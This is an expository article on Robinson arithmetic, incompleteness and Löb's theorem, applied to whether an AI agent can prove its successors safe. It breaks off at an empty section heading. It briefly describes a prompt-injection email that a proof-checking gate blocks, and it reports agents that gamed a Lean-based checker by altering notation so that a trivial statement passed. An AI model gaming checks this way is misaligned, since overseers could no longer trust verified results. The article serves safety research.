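# Robinson arithmetic, incompleteness, and whether an AI system can prove its own successors safe

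## What it means for a system to prove that it is safe

Robinson arithmetic is a set of seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication in the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It leaves out induction, the principle mathematicians usually rely on to prove that something is true of every number. The mathematician Raphael Robinson devised the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, it is the weakest system logicians usually consider when they study what axioms cannot settle.

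Any consistent set of axioms that contains these seven is subject to limits that Kurt Gödel began to prove in 1931. Since the early 2000s, researchers have asked whether the same limits apply to an AI system that may rewrite itself, or build another system, only after proving that the change is safe. In this research, a proof is a derivation from stated axioms that a machine can check line by line.

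### Theories and proofs

A *theory* is a set of axioms together with everything that follows logically from them. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, is Robinson arithmetic plus induction for every formula. A *proof* is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, the two lines "for every x, x + 0 = x" and "0 + 0 = 0" are a proof of the second. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, one case of induction for each formula, but it is *effectively axiomatised*, meaning that a program can recognise every axiom and so can also list the theorems.

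A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. In arithmetic, this is equivalent to having no proof of 0 = 1, because everything follows from a contradiction. A theory is *sound* if all its theorems are true of the ordinary natural numbers, which is a stronger condition. For example, Robinson arithmetic with the extra axiom "some number is neither even nor odd" is consistent but not sound.

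*Peano Arithmetic* (Cook, 2008) uses polynomials to show that the false axiom causes no contradiction. Its collection consists of zero and all polynomials in X with integer coefficients and a positive leading coefficient, and "add one" means adding 1 to the polynomial. The axioms of Robinson arithmetic all hold for these objects, so they cannot contradict one another. The collection includes the constants 0, 1, 2 and so on, which behave as usual. It also includes X, which is larger than every constant and is neither twice a member of the collection nor twice a member plus one. A structure that satisfies the axioms but has extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers is called a *non-standard model*. Peano arithmetic rules this one out, since induction proves that every number is even or odd. But it has other, much less tidy non-standard models, as does every theory to which Gödel's theorem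 applies. When logicians call a sentence of arithmetic true, they mean that it is true of the ordinary numbers.

A theory is *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and *decidable* if some program always halts and correctly outputs whether a given sentence is a theorem. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is both. More surprisingly, the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is also complete and decidable, as Alfred Tarski showed in 1948.

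Being able to list a theory's theorems does not make the theory decidable. A program can list the theorems of Peano arithmetic so that each one eventually appears, but if a sentence has not yet appeared, the list does not show whether it ever will. Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem. Systems of this strength have the first test but usually lack the second. In a complete theory, either the sentence or its negation must eventually appear, so the search always ends. Cook uses this to show that every complete, effectively axiomatised theory is decidable. Logicians also call a single sentence "undecidable" when a theory neither proves nor refutes it, though *independent* is the safer word.

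### Programs as numbers

A theory of numbers has no vocabulary for programs or proofs. Gödel solved this by representing texts as numbers. Moschovakis's lecture notes *Incompleteness and Undecidability* give each symbol a number: "not" gets 0, the equals sign gets 6, and the symbol "0" gets 10. A formula is then a list of numbers, which can be encoded as a single number, for instance by adding one to each entry and using the results as exponents on the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. The formula "0 = 0" is the list 10, 6, 10, which becomes 2¹¹ × 3⁷ × 5¹¹, or 218,700,000,000,000. Anyone can recover the formula by factoring that number.

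Questions about texts have now become questions about numbers. For example, a number codes a term (an expression such as S(0) + S(0), where S means "add one") if it is the code of "0", of S applied to a term with a smaller code, or of two terms with smaller codes joined by a plus sign. A program can therefore decide whether any given number codes a term by working up from smaller numbers. The same method works for formulas and for proofs, which are lists of formulas. The relation "y codes a proof of the formula that x codes" is tedious to write out in full, but a program can check every part of it. Putting "there is a y such that" in front of this relation gives the *provability predicate*, written □φ, which means that a proof of φ exists.

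A program is also a text, so it has a number, and so does the record of any finite part of its run. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Gödel’s Theorem (Part 2)* uses a formula of arithmetic, Halt(k), that is true exactly when Turing machine number k halts on input k. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer program.) The number k can belong to the same program that is searching for a proof about k, so an AI system that reasons in arithmetic can reason about its own source code just as it reasons about any other program's.

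### Safety as a claim about every step

Suppose a program must never output a particular string, such as the command that opens a valve. For any given n, we can check that the program doesn't output the string within n steps by running it for n steps. The program is safe if it passes this check for every n. Written in arithmetic, the claim that the program is safe is a *universal safety sentence*, which says that every step of a run passes a check that a program can carry out. Logicians call sentences of this form Π1. If the program takes inputs, a single number can code both the input and the step, so the sentence is still Π1.

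Proving a program unsafe takes different evidence from proving it safe. If the program outputs the forbidden string at step four million, anyone can run it that far and convert the record of the run into a proof, in Robinson arithmetic, that the safety sentence is false. If the program is safe, a run shows only that it has not output the string so far. Proving that it never will takes an argument that covers every step, for example, that every output instruction in the program prints only digits and the forbidden string contains a letter. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has the same logical form. Cook points out that if the conjecture is false, Peano arithmetic can certainly disprove it, since a counterexample and a little checking would be enough.

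Because of this asymmetry, a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic need only be consistent for its safety proofs to be right. If it proved a false safety sentence, the violation would happen at some definite step, and the theory would prove that too, contradicting itself. Consistency does not guarantee that proofs of danger are right. A consistent but unsound theory can prove that a harmless program outputs the string at some step, where that step is a non-standard element like X that no run reaches.

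Some safety requirements do not fit the form, which requires every breach to be detectable at some definite step. For example, no finite run can refute the requirement that "the program eventually shuts down when told to."

### An agent with a built-in checker

Suppose an agent cannot act until its built-in checker has accepted a proof that the action is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about agents like this in 2013. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their agent as having a goal in the form of a logical statement and taking an action only if it can prove that the action implies the goal.

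For most of the time since, the agent was a thought experiment. A recent design for ordinary commercial work comes close to it, though it puts the checker around the agent instead of inside it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a program called the Airlock that stands between an AI agent and its tools. In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. Every tool call must come with a proof that these clauses will hold throughout the call, in every situation compatible with what the agent can see. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. When an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, the agent tries, and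 the Airlock refuses. It can do this without detecting the trick, because the statement to be proved is false and no proof of it will pass the check.

Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one is routine, and the design leaves the search to the untrusted party. The design also permits more than a fixed rule would. A cap of 600 euros a night keeps the family within budget, but it forbids one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which would also be within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues prove more generally that if no program can decide which calls are safe, then any rule that a program can apply and that allows only safe calls must also block some safe ones. A proof-checking agent can be over-cautious too, since a safe action stays blocked until the agent has a proof.

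The guarantee is conditional. The proofs concern a model of what each tool can do, and they guarantee nothing where the model omits something that really happens. The Airlock must also itself write the statement to be proved. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that exploited another Lean-based system by changing its notation so that a trivial statement replaced the intended one. Their first listed assumption is *sound checking*, meaning that if the checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement holds.

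For a travel booking that last assumption looks modest. It looks less so when the action awaiting approval is to replace the checker, or to start a second agent that has a checker of its own. An agent that another agent builds or turns itself into is its *successor*. (The word is unlucky, because logicians also call "add one" the successor function.)

### Three questions that look alike

Arguments about whether such an agent can be safe tend to conflate three questions: whether one algorithm can decide the safety of every program, whether a theory can prove its own consistency, and whether a given agent can prove one particular successor safe. The answers can differ, and a theorem that settles one question may not settle the other two.

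The question about algorithms is whether a single procedure could take any program, always halt and always answer correctly whether that program is safe. This is difficult because the same procedure must work for every program. For one fixed program, a correct procedure trivially exists, since either the procedure that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" is right, even if nobody knows which. Rice's theorem, a general result about what algorithms can tell from a program's code, concerns this question. So does *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), which examines whether a gate can let through all and only the good modifications when a candidate's behaviour may depend on the gate itself.

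Self-proved consistency, by contrast, concerns whether a theory T can prove the sentence Con(T), which states that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. Con(T) is also a universal safety sentence. If a program lists the theorems of T and "0 = 1" is the forbidden string, Con(T) states that the program is safe. Löb's theorem, on when a theory can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable in that theory, bears on whether T can prove Con(T). Even if T cannot, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that mathematicians may still have a perfectly good proof of T's consistency that uses means from outside T.

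The question about a successor is the one an engineer would face. The theory is fixed, the successor's code can be inspected, and one proof would be enough. If the successor only prints "hello" and halts, the proof takes a few lines, whatever the answers to the other two questions. A successor that itself acts on proofs is harder to prove safe, because its behaviour depends on which proofs its checker will accept, and the first agent cannot go through them all beforehand. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes permission to perform one particular action from general permission to delegate actions to a second agent, and finds delegation harder to justify. Research on *tiling*, the persistence of a property from an agent to its successors, started from this case. Its first subjects, according to *Understanding Trust*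 (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), were logical agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion. How much such an agent must assume about its successor's proofs, and whether it can avoid trusting all of them, depends on how the two agents are built.

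## 1931 to 1953: why no added axioms make Robinson arithmetic decidable

When a theory neither proves nor refutes some sentence, an obvious remedy is to add an axiom that settles it. Kurt Gödel considered this remedy in the paper that founded the subject, *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931). By then, mathematicians had turned large parts of their field into formal systems, in which a few mechanical rules govern every proof. One of the largest was *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. Gödel showed that a related system, which he called P, leaves some sentences of arithmetic unsettled. According to Smith's *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, the official theorem also covers P extended with any axioms that a suitable mechanical test can recognise, as long as the enlarged theory is *ω-consistent*.

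A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves of each particular number that it has some property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Robinson arithmetic with the extra axiom "some number is neither even nor odd" is consistent but ω-inconsistent. Gödel's theorem therefore did not cover every consistent theory. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this limitation with a proof that needs only consistency. *How Much Propositional Logic Suffices for Rosser's Essential Undecidability Theorem?* (Badia, Cintula and colleagues, 2020) also credits Rosser's 1936 paper with the theorem that no consistent extension of Peano arithmetic is decidable. Alfred Tarski later called a consistent theory *essentially undecidable* if none of its consistent extensions in the same language is decidable.

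Gödel did not investigate how many of Peano arithmetic's axioms the argument needs. In 1950, Raphael Robinson found that seven simple axioms are enough. The standard account is *Undecidable Theories* (1953), which he wrote with Tarski and Andrzej Mostowski. The book calls Peano arithmetic P, and *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) explains that Robinson's theory was named Q because Q comes after P.

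### The seven axioms

Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, gives the axioms in symbols. In words and symbols, with S for "add one" and with x and y standing for any numbers, they are:

1. If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
2. Sx is never 0.
3. Every number other than 0 is Sy for some y.
4. x + 0 = x.
5. x + Sy = S(x + y).
6. x · 0 = 0.
7. x · Sy = (x · y) + x.

In the theory, the numeral for 1 is S0, the numeral for 2 is SS0, and so on. The proof of 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S0 + S0. Axiom 5 turns this into S(S0 + 0), and axiom 4 turns S0 + 0 into S0, which leaves SS0.

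Q cannot prove that 0 + x = x for every x. It does prove each instance. For example, 0 + SS0 becomes S(0 + S0), then SS(0 + 0), then SS0. But the proof gets longer as the number grows, and combining these proofs into one would require induction, which Q lacks. We can show that Q has no other proof by constructing a structure that satisfies its seven axioms but in which 0 + x = x fails. Take the ordinary numbers and add two new objects, a and b, with Sa = a and Sb = b. Let a + n = a and b + n = b for every ordinary n, and let x + a = b and x + b = a for every x. Axiom 5 still holds, since x + Sa and S(x + a) are both b, and x + Sb and S(x + b) are both a. Products can also be defined so that axioms 6 and 7 hold. But 0 + a is b, not a. Whatever Q proves holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms, so Q does not prove the general law. Since Sa = a, Q also does not prove that every number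 differs from its successor. *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness I* (Cheng, 2019) adds that Q cannot prove that addition is associative.

### What Q does prove: individual cases

Q is strong in another sense, because it settles every individual question that a program can answer. Let φ(x) be a formula with one variable, and let φ(n) be the sentence we get by replacing x with the numeral for n. The formula *represents* a set of numbers in a theory if the theory proves φ(n) for every n in the set and proves "not φ(n)" for every n outside it. Smith prefers the word "captures", and distinguishes this from expressing the set, which requires only that φ(n) be true for exactly the numbers in the set. Representing a set depends on the theory's axioms as well as its language, whereas expressing it depends only on the language.

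Robinson's main discovery was that Q represents every computable set and every computable relation between numbers. A set is computable if some program always halts and correctly answers whether a given number is in the set. The proof builds up from simple sentences.

Q proves every true equation between numerals, such as 3 + 2 = 5, by the method used for 1 + 1 = 2. It also refutes every false one. For example, if 2 = 3, then SS0 = SSS0, and two uses of axiom 1 give 0 = S0, which contradicts axiom 2.

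To state claims about all numbers up to some limit, we define x ≤ y to mean that z + x = y for some z. Simpson shows that, for each n, Q proves that the only numbers x with x ≤ n are 0, 1, 2, ..., n. A claim about every number up to n therefore reduces to finitely many cases. For example, Q can prove that no two numbers up to 6 multiply to 7, because there are only 49 products to work out.

If some number passes such a check, Robinson arithmetic can also prove that one does, because one example is enough. This covers every true claim that a program gives a certain output, since some number encodes the record of the run. Gödel showed how to describe such records using only addition and multiplication, by recovering each item in a list as the remainder of a division.

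The negative cases are harder to prove. Suppose a program always answers yes or no. If it answers no on input n, Q must prove that no number codes a run on n ending in yes. Checking each ordinary number is not enough, because the structure with a and b shows that Q's axioms allow other objects. Rosser's 1936 paper contains a device that solves this problem. Let φ(x) mean "some number z codes a run on x that ends in yes, and no number up to z codes a run on x that ends in no." Suppose the program answers no on n, and m codes that run. Q proves that every z satisfies z ≤ m or m ≤ z. If z ≤ m, then z is one of 0, 1, ..., m, and Q proves for each of these that it does not code a yes-run. If m ≤ z, then m is a number up to z that codes a no-run. In both cases z does not meet the condition in φ(n), so Q proves "not φ(n)". If the program answers yes, Q proves φ(n) by checking the code of that run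 and the finitely many numbers below it.

The 1953 book instead relies on Julia Robinson's theorem that every computable function can be built from a few starting functions. One of these gives the difference between a number and the largest square not exceeding it. Smith finds her construction ingenious but not very revealing.

### Why every consistent extension is undecidable

Suppose T is a consistent theory containing the axioms of Q, and some program decides T. Let φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … be the formulas with one variable, listed in an order that a program can compute. Let D be the set of numbers n for which T proves "not φₙ(n)", the negation of φₙ applied to its own number.

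D is computable. Given n, a program can write out the sentence "not φₙ(n)" and then use the decision program for T to check whether it is a theorem. So some formula represents D in Q. That formula appears in the numbering as φ_d for some number d. The next question is whether d is in D.

If d is in D, then Q proves φ_d(d), because φ_d represents D. T contains Q, so T proves it too. But by the definition of D, T also proves "not φ_d(d)". So T is inconsistent, contrary to what we supposed.

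If d is not in D, then Q proves "not φ_d(d)", because φ_d represents D. T therefore proves it too, which means that d is in D by definition, so this case is also contradictory.

So no program decides T. The proof assumes only that T is consistent and contains Q. The added axioms can be true or false, and finite or infinite in number, and no program need be able to recognise them. The set of all true sentences of arithmetic is one such theory, so no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are true.

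### From undecidable to incomplete

Since a complete, effectively axiomatised theory is always decidable, every consistent, effectively axiomatised extension of Q must be incomplete. This is a modern form of the first incompleteness theorem. (The second concerns whether such a theory can prove its own consistency.)

Adding an unsettled sentence as an axiom settles that sentence, but the enlarged theory is still a consistent, effectively axiomatised extension of Q, so another sentence remains unsettled. If a program repeats this step forever, choosing each axiom by a fixed rule and keeping the theory consistent, the union of all the theories meets the same conditions and is also incomplete.

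Rosser's proof produces a specific unsettled sentence, again by comparing code numbers. Gödel had shown how to write sentences that refer to their own code. Rosser used this to build a sentence R* that T proves equivalent to "for every number that codes a proof of R* in T, some number no larger codes a proof of the negation of R*."

Suppose T proves R*, and m codes the proof. Since T is consistent, it has no refutation of R*. Q then proves that m codes a proof of R* and that none of 0, 1, ..., m codes a refutation. So T also refutes R*, which contradicts its consistency. Now suppose T refutes R*, and m codes the refutation. Then T has no proof of R*, and Q proves that none of 0, 1, ..., m codes one. Q also proves that if any z above m codes a proof of R*, then a smaller number, m, codes a refutation. So T also proves R*, which again contradicts its consistency. T therefore neither proves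 nor refutes R*. Since no proof of R* exists, the condition R* expresses holds trivially, and R* is true.

### Carrying the result to other theories

Few working theories contain the axioms of Q exactly as written. Standard set theory (ZFC), for example, has no symbol for addition. The relevant condition is that a theory *interprets* Q, meaning that we can translate the language of Q into the theory's language and prove the translated axioms there. In set theory, we can translate 0 as the empty set and Sx as the set that contains x and all of x's members, with suitable definitions of "number", "plus" and "times".

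Any consistent theory T that interprets Q is also undecidable. If a program decided T, then the sentences of arithmetic whose translations T proves would form a consistent and decidable extension of Q, as Pakhomov, Murwanashyaka and Visser (2022) point out in *There Are No Minimal Essentially Undecidable Theories*. No such extension exists. Simpson concludes that ZFC, if consistent, is undecidable and incomplete.

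Even very weak theories can interpret Q. Wanda Szmielew and Tarski announced in 1950 that a small fragment of set theory interprets it. Its three axioms are that sets with the same members are equal, that there is an empty set, and that we can always add one more member to a set. Damnjanovic (2017), in *Mutual Interpretability of Robinson Arithmetic and Adjunctive Set Theory with Extensionality*, proves that Q and this theory interpret each other. Cheng gives the same result for a theory by Andrzej Grzegorczyk whose objects are texts, built by joining shorter texts. So a system cannot avoid the theorems just by reasoning about texts or sets instead of numbers.

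Any theory in the language of arithmetic that does not contradict Q is undecidable, even if it contains none of Q's axioms. Let U be such a theory, and let q be Q's seven axioms joined by "and". U with q added proves a sentence φ exactly when U alone proves "if q, then φ". A program that decided U would therefore also decide U with q added, which is impossible. If U has no axioms, its theorems are the logically valid sentences, so no program can decide which sentences are logically valid, as Alonzo Church proved in 1936. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) calls Tarski's proof that group theory is undecidable a classical use of this method.

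### Where the threshold lies

Cheng cites a theorem from the 1953 book that each of the seven axioms is necessary, because if we drop any one of them, the remaining six have a complete and decidable extension. Four of the seven cases are easy because a familiar or very small structure satisfies the remaining six axioms. The set of all sentences true in a structure is always complete, so we only need to check that this set is decidable.

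- Without axiom 2 (Sx is never 0), a structure whose only number is 0, with S0 = 0, will do.
- Without axiom 1 (different numbers have different successors), take just 0 and 1, with S1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 1. This is arithmetic that distinguishes only "none" from "some".
- Without axiom 3 (every number other than 0 is a successor), take the real numbers from 0 upwards, where ½ is not a successor. Tarski's decision procedure for the real numbers applies.
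- Without axiom 7 (the rule for x · Sy), take the ordinary numbers and let every product be 0. Only addition is left, and Presburger arithmetic is decidable.

The weakened theories are all still undecidable, since none of them contradicts Q, but an added axiom can now make them decidable.

Q is still not the weakest theory with the guarantee. The theorem depends on how we divide Q into axioms, and Pakhomov and colleagues note that we could also write Q as one long axiom. The 1953 book also describes a weaker theory, R, which replaces general laws of addition and multiplication with an infinite list of particular facts: every correct sum and product of numerals, the fact that different numerals stand for different numbers, and, for each n, the two facts about ≤ used in the argument for representability. These facts are enough for that argument, so R is essentially undecidable too. R cannot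 interpret Q, because an interpretation of Q's seven axioms would use only finitely many of R's axioms. Any finite set of R's axioms holds in some finite structure, while Q holds only in infinite ones.

A theory can be essentially undecidable even if its only arithmetical operation is "add one", so multiplication is not required. Cheng constructs examples from pairs of sets that no program can separate. In one such pair, A is the set of programs that output 0 when run on their own number, and B is the set of those that output 1. Suppose a program always halted with output 0 or 1, giving 1 for every member of A and 0 for every member of B. Run on its own number, it would have to output 1 if it output 0, and 0 if it output 1, so no such program exists.

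We can build a theory in a language with 0, S and one property P. Its axioms are m ≠ n for every two different numbers m and n, P(n) for every n in A, and "not P(n)" for every n in B. If a consistent extension of this theory were decidable, we could separate A from B by checking whether the extension proves P(n). No algorithm can do this, so the theory is essentially undecidable. Using work by Emil Jeřábek, Cheng shows that R interprets this theory but the theory does not interpret R.

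Pakhomov and colleagues proved that for every effectively axiomatised, essentially undecidable theory, there is another that is strictly weaker, meaning that the first interprets the second but not the other way round. Their argument is short for theories with finitely many axioms. If one such theory, W, had no strictly weaker one, a standard way of combining two theories would show that all the others interpret W. For each program, they construct a theory with finitely many axioms. If the program halts, this theory has a finite model, so it cannot interpret W. If the program never halts, the theory is either essentially undecidable or inconsistent, and in both cases it interprets W. A search can confirm that one finitely axiomatised theory interprets another by finding a translation and a few proofs. This search would therefore confirm that a program never halts, and running it alongside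 the program itself would decide whether the program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general.

The theory of the real numbers is decidable even though it covers polynomial equations and inequalities of every degree. For example, a program can always determine whether two discs moving along given polynomial paths will touch during the next minute. The method, quantifier elimination, replaces a claim that some number exists with an equivalent condition that doesn't mention that number. The claim "some x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" becomes b² − 4c ≥ 0. The whole numbers are among the real numbers, but no formula in this language defines the set of whole numbers. If one did, the theory would interpret Q and be undecidable. Similarly, no formula in the language of addition alone defines multiplication of whole numbers.

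### Which AI systems have beliefs of this kind

Accounts of Gödel's theorem often say that it applies to any "sufficiently expressive" system. For the beliefs of an AI system, meaning the sentences it accepts or would eventually accept, this comes to four conditions: some program can list the beliefs, they are closed under logic (whatever follows from accepted sentences is also accepted), they are consistent, and they interpret Q, R or another essentially undecidable theory.

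If any one of these conditions fails, incompleteness need not follow. The set of all arithmetical truths is complete, but no program can list it. The theory of the real numbers satisfies every condition except the last. Heck (2022) remarks in *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* that an inconsistent theory in ordinary logic is complete, since it proves everything. It is also decidable, by a program that always answers yes. Without closure under logic, a list of ten accepted sentences can include all seven axioms of Q, and a program can decide what is on the list by looking it up. The logic need not be classical, though. Badia and colleagues prove essential undecidability for a version of R in a much weaker logic, so a system is not exempt merely because it rejects, say, the rule that every sentence is either true or false.

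A theorem prover with fixed axioms fits the description well, if we count everything it could prove with unlimited time and memory. Its theorems are listable and closed under logic by design. Its axioms usually include enough arithmetic, and its users assume that it is consistent. The set of sentences it proves in any actual run is finite and does not meet the conditions. The incompleteness theorems still limit it in practice, because a sentence it could not prove with unlimited time and memory cannot be proved with less.

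If a program chooses the axioms that a learning agent adds, and the agent never withdraws any, then a program can list everything the agent ever accepts, and the resulting theory, if consistent, is incomplete. Running many such agents would still not settle every sentence. Mostowski proved that for any program-listable family of consistent extensions of R, there is one sentence that no theory in the family proves or refutes. Kurahashi (2022), in *Incompleteness and undecidability of theories consistent with R*, shows that this sentence can be one that implies all the axioms of R.

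An agent can escape incompleteness if its new axioms come from a source that no program can reproduce, or if it can revise what it has accepted. Suppose it goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one that has not yet led to a contradiction with its axioms and earlier choices. If a contradiction turns up later, it accepts the negation instead and revises the choices that depended on the original sentence. If the axioms are consistent, its opinion on every sentence eventually stops changing, and the final opinions form a complete and consistent theory. But that theory contains Q, so no program can decide it, and the agent has no general way to know which of its current opinions are final.

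A language model's outputs do not ordinarily form a theory, because the model may assert a sentence and deny one of its consequences, or answer the same question differently on two occasions. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such a collection of sentences, but the essential undecidability of Q does rule out one kind of ideal model. Suppose a model runs as a fixed program, answers "true" or "false" to every sentence of arithmetic, whatever its length, and answers "true" to the seven axioms of Q. The sentences it calls true then form a decidable set containing Q, so they cannot be both consistent and closed under logic. However well it is trained, the model must somewhere contradict itself or reject a consequence of sentences it accepts. A model that may also answer "I don't know" need not do either.

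These theorems do not show that a system cannot settle whether it or its successor is safe. Rosser's sentence R* has the form of a universal safety sentence, that every number passes a check. It is the safety sentence of a program that goes through the possible proofs in T and outputs a forbidden string if it finds a proof of R* without an equally early proof of the negation. That program is safe and T cannot prove that it is, but the program is constructed specifically for T, so nothing follows about programs written for other purposes. A safety sentence that one theory cannot prove may also be easy to prove in another. For example, a program that computes 0 + n for each n in turn, and raises an alarm if the answer is ever different from n, will never raise it. Q cannot prove this, but Peano arithmetic can, with a single use of induction.

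## 1931 to 1985: why a theory cannot vouch for its own proofs

Rosser designed his sentence only to be unprovable, but mathematicians wanted to prove Con(T), the sentence that T proves no contradiction. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show by elementary reasoning that the strong theories of modern mathematics are consistent. In October 1930 Gödel announced the second incompleteness theorem, that no method available within such a theory can prove the theory consistent. According to Cheng's *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2020), Gödel only sketched a proof in 1931 and never published the details he had promised. Hilbert and Paul Bernays later supplied them in a monograph.

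### What a theory must prove about its own proofs

The first incompleteness theorem only requires T to settle individual computations, which Q can do. The usual proof of the second also requires T to prove general facts about provability in T. In 1955 Martin Löb listed three such facts, now called the derivability conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* calls them a useful modification of the more complicated conditions Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939. Here □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ in T, and the arrow means "if … then".

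- *Checking*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- *Joining*: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). In words, T proves that if "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both provable, so is ψ.
- *Formalised checking*: T proves □φ → □□φ. In words, T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable.

Every effectively axiomatised theory that contains Q satisfies the checking condition. A proof of φ has a code number, and Q can reproduce the finite computation that checks whether that number codes a proof of φ.

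The joining condition requires more of T. To get a proof of ψ, we put the two given proofs end to end and add ψ as the last line. T must therefore prove that any two lists can be put end to end, as Salehi (2017) points out in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*. Q can prove this for two particular lists, but proving it for all lists normally takes induction.

Formalised checking is the hardest condition to establish, because T must prove that the checking computation works for every proof. The known arguments establish the more general condition that T proves σ → □σ for every sentence σ stating that a program gives a certain output. Salehi remarks that this argument is technical and few books include it. Peano arithmetic and set theory meet the general condition. Simpson finds it unclear whether Q does, and suggests that the answer may depend on how we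 write the provability predicate.

These conditions help explain the common claim that Gödel's theorems apply to any system that can "model itself". Q is already strong enough for self-reference. For any property A that we can write in arithmetic, we can construct a sentence B such that Q proves "B if and only if the code of B has property A". Let d(m) be the code of the sentence we get by replacing the variable in formula number m with the numeral for m. A program can compute d, so Q can represent it. Now take the formula "d(w) has property A", let k be its number, and replace w with the numeral for k. The result is B, the sentence "d(k) has property A", and d(k) is the code of B. Beyond self-reference, a theory must also be able to prove the joining and formalised checking conditions, which Q is too weak to verify in the usual way.

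### Löb's theorem

Gödel's own unprovable sentence states that it is not provable. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that states that it *is* provable, so that T proves "H if and only if □H". H could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, and neither option leads to an obvious contradiction. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, tells what followed. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on how we write the provability predicate, and constructed versions that give different answers. Löb then showed that any predicate satisfying his three conditions gives the same answer, which is that H is provable. He did so by proving a more general theorem:

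If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". By the construction above, we can choose L so that T proves L ↔ (□L → φ), where the double arrow means "if and only if". T then proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by checking.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by joining.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by joining.
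5. □L → □□L, by formalised checking.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, by assumption.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, from line 8 by the choice of L.
10. □L, from line 9 by checking.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

The argument resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then Santa Claus exists. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So it is true, and Santa Claus exists. The proof of Löb's theorem replaces "true" with "provable", which blocks the paradox at line 6, where we learn only that if L is provable, then φ is *provable*. To reach φ itself we need line 7, which T does not have for every φ.

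Henkin's question is now easy. T proves □H → H, since that is half of what defines H, so T proves H.

To derive the second incompleteness theorem, let φ be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. So if T is consistent and satisfies the three conditions, it does not prove Con(T).

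Conversely, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that Löb's theorem is essentially the second incompleteness theorem for T with "not φ" added. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T with "not φ" added proves that T does not prove φ. This amounts to proving that adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

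A consistent theory can prove that it is inconsistent. Let T be a consistent theory to which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies, and let T′ be T with the added axiom "T is inconsistent". Since T does not prove its own consistency, the new axiom causes no contradiction, so T′ is consistent. But T′ proves that T is inconsistent, and because T′ contains all of T's axioms, it also proves that T′ is inconsistent. T′ has no actual proof of a contradiction. In any model of T′, the code number of the supposed proof is non-standard, meaning that it is not one of the ordinary natural numbers.

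### What T can prove about its proofs one at a time

If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ → φ, because anything implies a theorem. Löb's theorem is the converse. So T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for exactly the sentences φ that T proves. For example, mathematicians would agree that if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove this only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* remarks that the sentences of this form that Peano arithmetic can't prove would greatly increase our confidence in it.

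For each particular number n, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ. If it doesn't, T can verify that by computation. But unless T proves φ, it cannot prove the claim for all n at once. Similarly, Q proves 0 + n = n for each particular n but cannot prove it for all n at once. Adding induction to Q fixes this, but adding axioms to T changes which proofs the claim is about, and Löb's theorem applies again to the larger theory.

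Suppose an agent accepts only what it can derive in T, and a reliable colleague reports having checked a proof of φ in T and then lost the file. With the file, the agent could check the proof and accept φ. The report gives it only □φ, the statement that φ is provable in T. To accept φ, the agent has to find a proof again, because it cannot prove in T that relying on such reports is safe in general. An agent has the same problem when it must approve a successor before seeing the successor's proofs. Research on the Löbian obstacle began with this problem in 2013.

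### The second theorem for Robinson arithmetic

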